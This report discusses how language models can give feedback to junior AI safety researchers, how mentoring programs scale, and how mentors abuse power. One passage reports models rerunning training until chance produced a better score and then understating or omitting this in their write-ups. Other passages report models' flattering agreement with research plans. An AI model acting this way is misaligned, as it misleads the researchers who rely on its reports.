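| Checking code | The code, its purpose, and a small input with a known output | Run that input, then plant a bug and see whether the model finds it |
| Suggesting directions | Past results, including failures, and limits on time and computing | Search for earlier work and ask a researcher in the area to rank the suggestions |
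| Coaching over weeks | A log of predictions, results and decisions, and the deadline | Compare the predictions with the results every month, and show the schedule to a person |

A record of past experiments is probably the most useful thing to give a language model when asking it for criticism or ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 records of experiments on training and running language models. Models given knowledge drawn from such records ranked untried changes more accurately. The correlation between their ranking and the true order rose by 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding this knowledge could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

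When a model has written the code, the first thing to check is whether the training used data meant for testing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models direct experiments on eight AI research problems. Training on the validation data was the most common violation, found in 33 percent of the submissions they disqualified.

### Comments on finished papers

The first large study used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, compared its comments with those of human reviewers on 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. On the conference papers, GPT-4's points overlapped with an individual reviewer's by 39 percent on average, compared with 35 percent for two human reviewers. The comments were specific to each paper.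 When the researchers swapped them between similar papers in the same journal, the overlap with human reviews fell from 31 percent to less than 1 percent.

GPT-4 was about 11 times less likely than human reviewers to comment on novelty and twice as likely to ask for more datasets. Human reviewers were nearly seven times as likely to ask for ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Of 308 researchers who tried the system on their own papers, 57 percent found the comments helpful or very helpful, but they had volunteered. Agreement with reviewers is also a low standard for GPT-4 to meet, because reviewers agree so little with each other.

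The best-designed experiment gave AI feedback to reviewers, not authors. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 ICLR 2025 reviews to receive feedback. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 pointed out vague criticisms, misunderstandings and rude remarks, at a cost of about 50 cents per review. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent revised their review, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. The 26.6 percent excludes selected reviews that got no feedback, but counting all of those as unrevised lowers it only to 22 percent.

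Two researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revisions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89 times. Thakkar and colleagues chose cases where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, so this result doesn't describe the average reviewer. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. The trial is good evidence that people act on specific feedback, but it didn't test whether they wrote better reviews the next time without feedback.

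Newer systems comment on the research itself. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, offered authors a review before they submitted to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, or ICML, one on machine learning. The tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions. Of the 857 authors who answered a survey, over 90 percent found the tool helpful, and 31 percent of ICML respondents ran new experiments because of it. But only 56 percent of STOC respondents and 65 percent of ICML respondents thought the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Experienced authors can still find such feedback helpful because they discard a wrong comment in a minute, while a junior researcher may spend a week on it.

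Feedback from language models may matter most to researchers with less access to established feedback networks. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of AI review systems, describes a larger effect on these authors. It also covers the AAAI-26 conference, where all 22,977 main-track papers in full review received an AI review. Survey respondents often preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and research suggestions. But according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), they also complained of nitpicking, misreadings and reviews so long that they created extra work.

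### Systems built as mentors

METIS is an assistant meant to take undergraduates from a first idea to a paper. It works out what stage a project has reached, searches the literature and research guides, and keeps a memory between sessions. In *METIS*, Kumar, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had three language models compare the assistant's answers with those of general models on 90 prompts. The judges preferred METIS to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 71 percent of cases and to GPT-5 in 54 percent, though the result against GPT-5 could easily be chance.

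The scores for how useful students would find the advice also came from language models, which played the role of students. Fifty people tested METIS for a median of 24 hours and rated its helpfulness 4.2 out of 5 on average. Kumar and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone learned to do research, so the evidence for METIS as a mentor is mainly the scores that language models gave to other models' advice.

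The evidence is better for using language models to help a human teacher give feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 354 undergraduates in a large course. Some received feedback from people who could see AI suggestions while writing it, and others from people who worked without them. The first group revised their work better. A mentor could use a model in the same way, for example by choosing the two comments that matter from its list of twelve.

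No AI safety program appears to have published a trial of AI mentoring. A program could start with a small one, giving half its fellows AI comments on their research plans and having graders score the final versions without knowing who received comments.

### Models' judgment about what to pursue

The closest evidence for alignment comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program project that tested how often models prefer the same AI safety proposal as experienced researchers do. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs of proposals, against an estimated 77 percent for a human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The researchers' preferences could also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

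Models have also done poorly at carrying a project through. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. The goal was to match the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of that gain, while Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

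Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Anyone who lets a model summarize an experiment should therefore ask how many runs there were and look at the logs.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. They knew that an AI had written the work, which may have made them harsher.

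The study is most useful for showing how the agents handled feedback. AI reviews of their drafts included many of the faults that the human authors later considered most serious, such as hand-picked test cases, but these were listed among many minor faults, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments, and relied too heavily on the most lenient reviewing tool. A junior researcher with a long AI review and no mentor could easily make the same mistakes.

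Jaffe and Sherburn's results are much more favorable. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of their eight problems. On the other seven, it needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the problems were chosen in advance, and each experiment quickly produced a score. A fellow with a fixed question and a trustworthy measure should probably take a model's advice on what to try next, even over a mentor's, but the results offer little evidence about whether a model can judge which questions are worth asking.

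The same difference explains why models do so well in mathematics, where a reader or a computer can check a proof. In *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026), researchers asked a model to improve on an old unpublished manuscript in economic theory. Its result was as good as the one they had reached by bringing in a first-year doctoral student, though this was a single problem. Google's tool found 90 percent of 29 known proof errors in published papers, while one ordinary query to the underlying model found 55 percent. Researchers can rule out a false alarm about a proof in some hours, but they may need a year to discover that advice about a research direction was bad.

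### One plan, two requests

In this invented example, a fellow wants to make a model more honest about its mistakes. The fellow plans to spend three weeks training a small open model on 2,000 conversations in which an assistant admits an error, then challenging 300 of the model's wrong answers and counting how often it admits the mistake.

The first request reads, "We think this is a strong plan for making models more honest. It's ready to run, maybe?" The reply praises the design and suggests adding two larger models and another set of questions. These are reasonable additions, but nothing in the reply could lead the researchers to stop the project.

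The way a researcher words a request can make a model more likely to agree. In tests on factual questions, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that presenting an opinion as shared with the model, as in "we think", did the most to make models go along with it, while attributing it to another AI did the least. Sounding unsure doesn't prevent agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and almost all agreed more often with a suggestion ending in "maybe?" than with one ending in "right?". Stating a settled preference raised agreement by 24 points on average.

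Language models may be especially likely to overpraise research plans because plans have no answer key. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses on moral reasoning but only 0.3 percent of those on chemistry.

The second request leaves out who wrote the plan and what they hope to find. It reads, "Suppose this experiment took three weeks and the result meant nothing. What is the most likely reason? What is the quickest test of that reason, and what result would show that you are wrong?" The reply points out that the training may teach the model to back down whenever someone challenges it, and suggests challenging correct answers as well.

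The fellow tries this in two days, with 200 training conversations. Before training, the model admits a mistake on 30 of 100 wrong answers and falsely admits one on 10 of 100 correct answers. After training, the figures are 80 and 74. The gap between wrong and correct answers has shrunk from 20 points to 6, so the model now admits mistakes almost regardless of whether it made one. The original plan would have recorded only the rise from 30 to 80, which would have looked like a success. The fellow adds training conversations in which the assistant politely defends a correct answer. If false admissions had stayed near 10, the fellow could have dismissed the objection and kept the plan.

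Asking a model for a testable reason is safer than asking it for a verdict. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research plans from ICLR submissions, removed the results, and used reviewers' scores to label each plan sound or weak. Twelve models judged the plans under an ordinary prompt, then under a strict one with instructions to call a plan weak unless it was clearly strong. The last two rows of the table apply the models' average error rates to all 1,099 plans, 42 percent of which were labeled weak.

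| | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak plans approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound plans approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Chance that an approved plan is weak | 37% | 28% |
| Chance that a rejected plan is weak | 69% | 47% |

If a model approves a plan under the ordinary prompt, the chance that the plan is weak falls only from 42 to 37 percent, and if it rejects the plan under the strict prompt, which tells it to be harsh, the chance rises only to 47 percent. A fellow learns more from a rejection under the ordinary prompt or an approval under the strict one.

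The models were older than today's best, and they differed a lot. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every plan, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate overall. The reviewers had also seen the full papers, but when 12 researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing the results, the models still approved 65 percent of the plans the researchers thought were weak.

A model asked for a fatal flaw will nearly always supply one. To find out how much its objections mean, the fellow can send the same request with an old, unpublished plan from the mentor's group that is known to have worked. If the model raises an equally alarming objection to that plan, the fellow should ignore how serious its objections sound and rely on the tests.

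### Similar advice, false references and leaks

Models tend to give different people the same ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose experiments based on seven recent papers, and another system tried to run all 415 proposals. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new, but 44 percent of the 415 matched lists of obvious follow-ups. For one paper, the four larger models each proposed experiments twice, and all eight attempts began with the same check. The models' top choices were not demonstrably better than the experiments they had written down first, so a junior researcher can use such a list but should not rely on the models' ranking.

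It is less clear how much this narrows a whole field. In a pilot study with 24 researchers, *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) found that AI-generated directions converged for two pairs of researchers but not for the other 20 people. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that code submitted to Kaggle's programming contests had become more alike in wording, but found no sign that the approaches had become more alike.

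The larger problem may be that models' ideas are weak in the details. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with the work of human researchers and found that models could identify the directions a field was pursuing but fell short on concrete approaches. A junior researcher can ask several models for the ten most obvious follow-ups to a paper and assume that somebody is already working on any idea the models suggest.

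Invented references are easy to catch because a search shows that the paper doesn't exist, and Google's tool runs that search itself. It is harder to notice when a model exaggerates what a real paper found. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested this with 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that 98 percent of the questions were unstudied, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers said so plainly. A junior researcher who reads the other answers might abandon an open question.

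Zyskind raised the figure to 95 percent by combining the model's separate judgment with checks of the cited papers. A junior researcher can do something similar by asking the model only whether anyone has answered their exact question, then reading the relevant passage in each paper it cites.

Confidential work can leak whenever someone pastes it into an outside service. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study sent their drafts to three external reviewing tools. A person who did this with an unpublished paper would be giving it to three more organizations. Juniors should ask their supervisor which services they may use, and whether the provider stores what they enter or trains on it. For alignment researchers, a leak can also spoil an evaluation if test questions end up in training data, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks private.

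### Relieving mentors or removing practice

*AI-Supervisor* (2026) takes the most optimistic position, that AI can automate research supervision. It argues that professors are overwhelmed and human supervision cannot grow to meet demand. The shortage is real in alignment research too, but models have done too poorly on open questions to take over decisions about research direction. A more modest version of the claim is convincing, because if a model catches a missing baseline before a meeting, the mentor can spend the meeting on whether the result matters.

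However, junior researchers may not learn to look for missing baselines if a language model finds them first. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can do and assess them independently. Some people who commented on the AAAI reviews feared that reviewing skill would decline over the long term.

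The studies of logic puzzles and Codeforces users give this worry some support, though neither was about research, and the harm seems to depend on whether people use AI to learn or to avoid the work. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) leaves to future work the question of whether heavy AI use changes how researchers acquire and keep their skills.

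Before asking a model for feedback on a plan, a junior researcher should write down the three strongest objections to it and guess which is most serious. Afterwards, they should record any objection they missed that a test or the mentor confirmed. If they miss as many in week ten as in week two, their judgment isn't improving even though their plans are, and the mentor should have them criticize the next few plans without a model. This approach makes more sense than banning models until a junior is competent, which would be hard to enforce and would deprive people without a mentor of the only quick criticism they can get.

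## Supervising in groups and training new mentors

Language models can't yet take over decisions about research direction, so a program that wants to supervise more people has to give each mentor more juniors or find more mentors. Giving each mentor more juniors can make it harder to find new mentors later, because a junior who gets little attention may never learn enough to mentor anyone.

### How far a mentor's hours stretch

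A typical MATS fellow gets about 24 hours of a mentor's time over 12 weeks. In fall 2025, SPAR expected over 200 mentees on about 80 projects, or about 2.5 per project. Its mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, so if each project has one mentor, each mentee's share over 12 weeks is about 10 to 48 hours.

But SPAR says mentees typically work only 5 to 20 hours a week. If they work 10 hours and the mentor gives the minimum, there is one hour of mentoring for every 12 or so hours of research. At MATS, where fellows work full-time, there is one for every 20. Part-time projects let a mentor reach more people, but they don't necessarily produce more research per hour of mentoring. SPAR requires mentees to submit regular written reports to keep projects moving between meetings (*Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*).

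AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, relies much less on senior researchers. Its ninth edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five per project (AI Safety Camp). In the 2026 edition, participants worked 10 hours a week and teams met weekly, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's event listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. One year of a doctorate, or a completed program such as MATS or the Camp itself, is enough research experience to lead a team (AI Safety Camp).

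The organizers report that projects in 2025 led to published papers, community resources and grants for further research (AI Safety Camp). A former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, thought that it had lower-quality projects and more junior people than MATS, but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. The lower cost is a strong argument for the Camp when money is short, but a weaker one now that experienced mentors are scarcer than money. However, the Camp also uses few experienced mentors.

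Algoverse, an online research program for students, uses lead researchers alongside mentors who don't need to be experts in the topic. A non-expert can keep a team on schedule and ask whether it has a baseline, but someone else has to notice if the research question is bad.

Commenting on a single paper takes far less time. Báez Santamaría, Somayajula and Yamaguchi (2026), in *EACL 2026 Student Research Workshop*, describe a program that found experienced researchers to comment on students' drafts before submission to a workshop at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. The organizers emailed 973 people. Thirty-nine volunteered, and 28 of them met the requirements and had a valid reviewing profile. Seven of the 12 mentors who answered a survey had spent two to four hours. Mentors read 1.62 papers each on average, so a typical paper got perhaps 1 to 2.5 hours.

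Most students who responded rated the mentoring good to excellent. The main complaints were about time and unclear expectations. Some mentors didn't know how many rounds of comments to give, and some students didn't know whether they could ask a follow-up question.

Students submitted 32 of the 40 mentored papers to the workshop, which accepted 10. It rejected one of the 32 (3.1 percent) without review, compared with 20 of the 138 papers (14.5 percent) whose authors had no mentor. Báez Santamaría and colleagues call this difference a strong sign that the program works. But the program had turned away 12 of its 53 drafts for faults such as using the wrong template before any mentor read them, so the mentored papers had already passed a similar check. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the mentored papers' favor about 6 percent of the time. The organizers doubt that the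 three weeks between the last feedback and the deadline are long enough to improve the research much.

| Format | Juniors per mentor or lead | Mentor's time per junior | Admitted | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS main phase | Varies by stream | About 24 hours | About 1 in 18 | Research project and talk |
| SPAR | 2 or 3 per project | 10 to 48 hours | About 1 in 12 | Project presented at a demo day |
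| AI Safety Camp | About 5 per team | Weekly team meeting | Not stated | Anything from a paper to a community resource |
| EACL workshop | 1 or 2 papers | 1 to 2.5 hours per paper | 40 of 53 drafts | Revised draft |

Hackathons and office hours let each mentor help the most people. If three mentors each spend ten hours helping 40 people at a weekend hackathon, each participant gets 45 minutes, mostly shared with a team. That can be enough to unblock an experiment or show someone they enjoy research. In a weekly open office hour, a mentor can answer four questions at 15 minutes each, but this only helps people who already know what to ask.

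### Neel Nanda's training phase

Neel Nanda combines group teaching with close supervision of a few people. In winter 2023–24 he took 30 trainees for a remote program of nearly five weeks. For the first three weeks, they watched him do research live, attended his lectures, brainstormed open problems, discussed papers and programmed in pairs. They spent the last two on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda then admitted ten people to the main program, mostly based on their sprints, and the successful pairs continued their projects. He had seen two weeks of each person's research before committing to months of supervision, and nobody had to spend the start of the main program looking for a topic.

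Another 14 people joined as auditors, knowing they could not advance. Rocket and colleagues take their interest as evidence that the training was worthwhile in itself. The auditors could also do the sprint, but as far as MATS knows, none finished it. Letting 44 people watch a lecture instead of 30 takes almost no extra mentor time, but a sprint takes two weeks of a participant's time, and few people will give that up without a place to compete for.

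The format has changed little since. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) again announced about eight research places for 32 trainees, or one for every four, down from one for every three in 2023–24. The first three weeks are now part-time and largely self-directed, with short research projects alongside other trainees. Nanda warns applicants in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that "there's one of me and 30+ of you".

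Nanda checks in with each pair for 1.5 hours a week, so he can supervise eight people in six hours. Meeting each of them alone for the two hours that a typical MATS mentor gave would take 16 hours. Working in pairs does not seem to have hurt their output, since he reports that all his recent fellows have published at a leading machine learning conference. But they had passed two demanding rounds of selection, and pairs chosen less selectively might need much more help.

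Trainees who are not selected can still benefit. In the summer 2025 round, five of them found other MATS mentors through the training phase, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints, so the training phase takes more of his time than the group sessions alone. The median trainee rates the training phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as useful as what they would otherwise have done, although Nanda acknowledges that some find the competition very stressful. Jay Bailey, who was not selected in 2022–23, said the training had helped him work out whether to pursue interpretability long term.

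### What survives in a group, and what doesn't

Group teaching works well for material that is the same for everyone, such as background knowledge and standard techniques, and for watching an expert react to a new result. Groups also give juniors collaborators. Of the MATS fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort who did not name mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, half named their peers.

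Group supervision works less well for correcting a particular person's judgment. Nanda describes research taste as slow to learn but very quick to use, so a short check-in can save a pair of researchers weeks of work, but only after he has heard about their experiment. In a one-hour meeting of six people with separate projects, each gets ten minutes of comments on their own work and hears 50 minutes about other people's. Those 50 minutes are useful if the projects are similar and the listeners try to predict what the mentor will say. If one person is working on interpretability and the next on export controls, most of the hour is useless to most of the people there.

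People are also less likely to admit in front of others that they are lost, especially when they are competing for places. A mentor who has watched 30 people for five weeks can write a detailed reference for only a few of them. Students in large academic groups were more likely to leave research. The reason is unclear, but a program with large groups should watch for people who go quiet.

Several MATS mentors therefore mix formats. One mentor listed by MATS works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and when people can trust them, and by default offers each fellow a one-on-one hour every week and a two-hour group meeting. Arthur Conmy, who works for Nanda at Google DeepMind and was once his fellow, holds a one-hour group meeting each week and fairly often adds meetings to check how fellows are doing.

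### From fellow to lead mentor

Former fellows can take on responsibility gradually, and the easiest way to start is as a teaching assistant or grader. In winter 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded fellows' research plans against a set of criteria, and several others led weekly discussions of AI safety strategy. Many fellows wanted those discussions led more firmly, so having recently been a fellow was evidently not enough preparation for leading one.

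Next, a former fellow can help newcomers with research while someone else remains responsible. In his MATS profile, *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy says he tries to pair new fellows with people already in their extension phase. In the "megastream", a group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere who share an application, each project has a primary mentor who sets its main milestones. Co-mentors attend meetings as needed and give feedback. A new mentor can practice as a co-mentor without the fellow bearing all the consequences of a bad decision.

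Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, said on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety* that many fellows first lead projects at AI Safety Camp or SPAR, some while still at MATS. SPAR lets senior doctoral students and professionals propose any project within its areas, but junior doctoral students and MATS fellows have to stay close to their existing research. This rule is sensible because someone who has finished only one project knows the likely mistakes in that subject but few of those in others.

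Becoming a lead mentor at MATS is harder. For summer 2026, 275 people applied to mentor, compared with 87 for winter 2024–25, and 30 advisors helped review them. MATS accepted the top 10 percent outright and rejected the bottom 40 percent. It chose among the rest partly by research area and, for returning mentors, by ratings from their fellows and MATS staff. Kidd says that at least 100 mentors MATS turned down were good enough, and that he has passed their names to other programs over the last two or three years.

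Nobody seems to have published a count of how many former fellows now mentor. MATS had 631 alumni in August 2026 and reports that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, but not all of them necessarily mentor. MATS had about 100 mentors that summer. Even if all of them were former fellows, they would be only about 16 percent of its alumni, though other alumni mentor elsewhere, as Joseph Bloom did at LASR.

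### What training new mentors get

New mentors mostly learn by mentoring. SPAR offers them guidance on choosing applicants and resources to support the collaboration. Kairos does a little more for people who mentor the organizers of student AI safety groups. Its *Apply to mentor AI safety groups* describes one online training session at the start, a check-in with staff after the second week's meetings, and a couple more check-ins later. But this prepares people to advise on running a group, not on research. The EACL workshop had no guidelines for mentors when it began recruiting, and those it then wrote turned out to need more detail.

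In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors reported that their mentoring ability had improved by 18 percent on average. This figure is hard to interpret because mentoring ability has no unit and people are poor judges of their own teaching. One mentor gave a more concrete answer, saying they expected to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two, and estimated that MATS had brought this forward by three to six months. Taking more interns shows confidence, but not necessarily skill. MATS could check whether mentors' skill improved by comparing the ratings it already collects from fellows in the same mentors' first and second cohorts.

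A better introduction for new mentors could be short. A new mentor could sit in on three of an experienced mentor's meetings, then run meetings while the experienced mentor watches. After each meeting, the two could compare what they noticed. For example, a new mentor who gave eight suggestions in half an hour may not have noticed that the fellow stopped contributing after the third. The new mentor and the fellow should also agree in writing on how often to meet, how quickly to answer messages and how many drafts the mentor will read, since these were the most common source of problems in the EACL program.

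### How fast the supply of mentors can grow

A simple model shows which of these things matters most. The numbers are illustrative. Let *M*(*t*) be the number of mentors in year *t*, *k* the number of fellows each takes a year, *p* the share of fellows who become mentors three years later, and *d* the share of mentors who stop each year. Then

*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*)*M*(*t*) + *p* · *k* · *M*(*t* − 2).

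The first term is the mentors who stay. The second is the new ones, who were fellows three years before. If each mentor takes two fellows a year, the number of mentors eventually grows at these rates:

| Share of fellows who become mentors | 10% of mentors stop each year | 20% stop each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% a year | −8% a year |
| 10% | 7% a year | 0% a year |
| 20% | 18% a year | 12% a year |

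The supply of mentors is stable when *pk* equals *d*, that is, when each year's fellows eventually provide as many mentors as leave in a year. Persuading existing mentors to continue therefore matters about as much as producing new ones. Shortening the time fellows take to become mentors matters less when growth is slow. In the 7 percent case, cutting that time from three years to one would raise growth only to 10 percent, while doubling the share of fellows who become mentors would raise it to 18 percent.

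Doubling the number of fellows per mentor increases the supply of mentors as much as doubling the share of fellows who go on to mentor, because only the product of the two, *p* × *k*, matters. This assumes that larger groups don't make fellows less likely to become mentors. If mentors take four fellows instead of two and the share falls from 10 to 5 percent, the supply of mentors grows no faster. Training twice as many people may still be worth doing, but it would not ease the mentor shortage. A program that expands its groups should therefore track how many members later mentor, as well as how many get jobs.

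Demand is growing faster than any of the rates in the table. Applications to MATS have risen by about 37 percent a year. If each mentor takes two fellows and 10 percent of mentors leave, about 44 percent of fellows would have to become mentors to keep pace. The model leaves out mentors who never did a fellowship, such as professors and company researchers. They may be a larger source of new mentors than former fellows for now, since the number of people applying to mentor at MATS has more than doubled each year, far faster than training fellows could explain.

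### Does rapid growth lower standards?

Programs that run out of experienced mentors may turn to people who have barely started doing research. SPAR grew from 46 projects in spring 2025 (SPAR) to over 130 a year later, which is difficult without some inexperienced mentors. These mentors may teach the one method that happened to work for them, and if their mentees start mentoring a year later, a mistake can spread before anyone senior notices it. Kidd recalls a memo that warned against letting in too many weak newcomers, who might publish bad ideas. He disagrees with parts of it but took seriously its point that early choices about research directions can influence a young field for a long time.

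Standards have not visibly fallen at MATS. The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data found that mentors' ratings of fellows held steady, but those ratings don't measure the quality of the mentors. The number of good mentors MATS turns away is better evidence, because it suggests that programs could grow for a while without accepting mentors who are clearly unready.

A lack of volunteers may limit the number of mentors more than high standards do. The EACL workshop required mentors to have at least four papers at major conferences and extensive reviewing experience, but dropping every requirement would have added at most 11 mentors. The other 934 people it emailed never volunteered. Programs might gain more from finding out why researchers don't volunteer than from accepting less experienced mentors.

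People usually defend junior mentors by arguing that those who have just learned something teach it well, because they remember what confused them and experts may have forgotten. This is plausible for setting up tools, running a first experiment and reading a difficult paper, though nobody appears to have tested it in alignment research. The findings on early-career professors don't show whether it holds for junior mentors, since those professors all had doctorates already. Having recently been a beginner also doesn't help much with judging whether a question is worth three months of work, the skill new mentors have practiced least.

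A program can use both kinds of mentor on the same project. A recent fellow could run it from week to week, while a senior researcher spends an hour on the proposal and another on the first results. Ten projects would take 20 hours of senior time, less than a typical mentor spends on one MATS fellow. The senior researcher would need the authority to stop a project at the proposal stage, because a new mentor who has spent weeks writing the proposal will find it hard to give up the project.

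## Preventing and handling abuse of power by mentors

A mentor with the authority to stop a project can also refuse to vouch for the person who ran it. Fellows mostly seem happy with their mentors. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort rated the mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average. But a few fellows could have had very bad experiences without lowering the average much. If 60 of the 63 fellows had given 8.5 and the other three had given 1, the average would still have been 8.1.

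### Where a mentor's power comes from

References matter so much in hiring that one lukewarm letter can keep a junior researcher from getting a job. A mentor's endorsement also affects extension funding. Mentors usually have a large say in who is listed as an author on a paper and in what order. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60 percent of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to their career, so losing first authorship is a serious setback.

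Housing and visas can increase the dependence. MATS used the same Berkeley campus for offices and housing that winter, so a fellow who left the program might also have had to find somewhere to live. A junior whose visa depends on a job or a university place may have to leave the country if they lose it.

The field is also small, and the same people may be a researcher's employers, funders, housemates and friends. One MATS mentor, for example, knew or was friends with at least one applicant. A fellow who falls out with a mentor may therefore meet the mentor's friends on a hiring panel or grant committee. The *Code of Conduct* (2022) of Math Alliance, a mentoring program for mathematicians, reminds members that fear of retaliation can make it hard for juniors to express discomfort, turn down advances or report violations.

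### What counts as abuse

Most kinds of abuse resemble something legitimate, which is one reason why complaints are hard to judge.

| Harm | Example of abuse | Legitimate behavior that can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Ignoring a fellow for a month and objecting when they ask someone else | Being busy for a week and giving notice |
| Taking credit | Presenting a fellow's result as one's own | Being a co-author after a real contribution |
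| Overwork | Endorsing only fellows who work every weekend | Asking for a few long days before an agreed deadline |
| Exploiting unpaid work | Keeping a volunteer on routine tasks after promising training | A volunteer project with agreed hours and an end date |
| Retaliation | Withholding a reference because the fellow complained | Declining to recommend someone whose work was weak |

Some policies define retaliation too narrowly for research supervision. MESA's *Code of Conduct*, written for a research summer school, covers only retaliation against people who report discrimination or harassment. Under that definition, a mentor who punished a fellow for disputing author order would not be retaliating.

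The US National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018) divides sexual harassment into three forms. Gender harassment is hostile or demeaning behavior toward members of one gender, such as remarks that women are not clever enough for science. Unwanted sexual attention means unwelcome advances, including assault. Sexual coercion makes a job, a grade or other favorable treatment depend on sexual activity. Gender harassment is by far the most common, and when it is severe or frequent it can do as much harm as an isolated case of coercion.

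### How common it is

Nobody knows how often mentors in alignment programs abuse their power. No program appears to publish the number of complaints about mentors or what happened afterwards. Even older sciences had almost no research on harmful mentoring when *Where's My Mentor?!* (2019) examined it among undergraduates in life science laboratories. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) links some bad experiences with mentors to students leaving, especially students from underrepresented groups.

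Better figures exist on sexual harassment, though they are at least eight years old. The National Academies found that 20 to 50 percent of women students in science, engineering and medicine experienced harassing behavior from any source. A University of Texas survey, which counted harassment by faculty or staff separately, found that about 20 percent of women studying science and 27 percent of those studying engineering had experienced it (American Geosciences Institute, 2018). These rates cover years at a university, so they do not apply to a 12-week program. They also include gender harassment, which many people don't think of as sexual harassment.

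The wording of a survey matters for the same reason. According to the National Academies, more than half of working women report harassing behavior when researchers ask about specific acts, but fewer than 20 percent of those women call it sexual harassment. A survey whose only question was "Have you been sexually harassed?" would therefore miss most of them.

Complaint counts are an unreliable measure of abuse because formal reporting is the least common response to harassment. Suppose ten fellows in a program have a serious problem with a mentor and one reports it. The next year, the program appoints someone fellows trust to receive complaints. Only six fellows have a problem, but three report it. Complaints have tripled, though 40 percent fewer people were harmed. A program should therefore run anonymous surveys about specific behavior and not treat a lack of complaints as good news.

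The National Academies found that the strongest predictor of harassment is an organization's climate, meaning how risky people think it is to complain, whether they expect to be taken seriously, and whether offenders face consequences. Features of academic science such as male-dominated leadership, isolated workplaces and trainees' dependence on one senior person also raise the risk. Alignment programs may share some of these features.

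### TIME's reporting on effective altruism

Many alignment researchers came to the field through effective altruism. TIME's *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (2023) describes seven women's accounts of misconduct in that movement, from harassment to sexual assault. TIME interviewed more than 30 people and checked the accounts against messages, documents and the memories of people the women had told at the time. Many of the women wanted to remain anonymous because a small number of people and organizations controlled the best jobs.

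The account closest to mentoring concerns an influential man whose role included steering promising students toward sought-after jobs. One woman says he arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She says she was surprised to learn she would be staying in his home, and that he made an explicit sexual remark when she arrived. If her account is right, she depended on him for both the job and a place to stay.

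TIME also describes a San Francisco group house where two women accused a man who helped run it of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Other residents brought in a mediator known in the community. One of the women recalls the mediator saying they should never go to the police, and the other felt strongly urged not to. Both said they filed police reports anyway, and the police confirmed that the reports existed. The mediator told TIME that involving the police can retraumatize people, and that others had misrepresented her words. In another dispute, she advised both sides while dating the accused man, though she did not consider this an official mediation.

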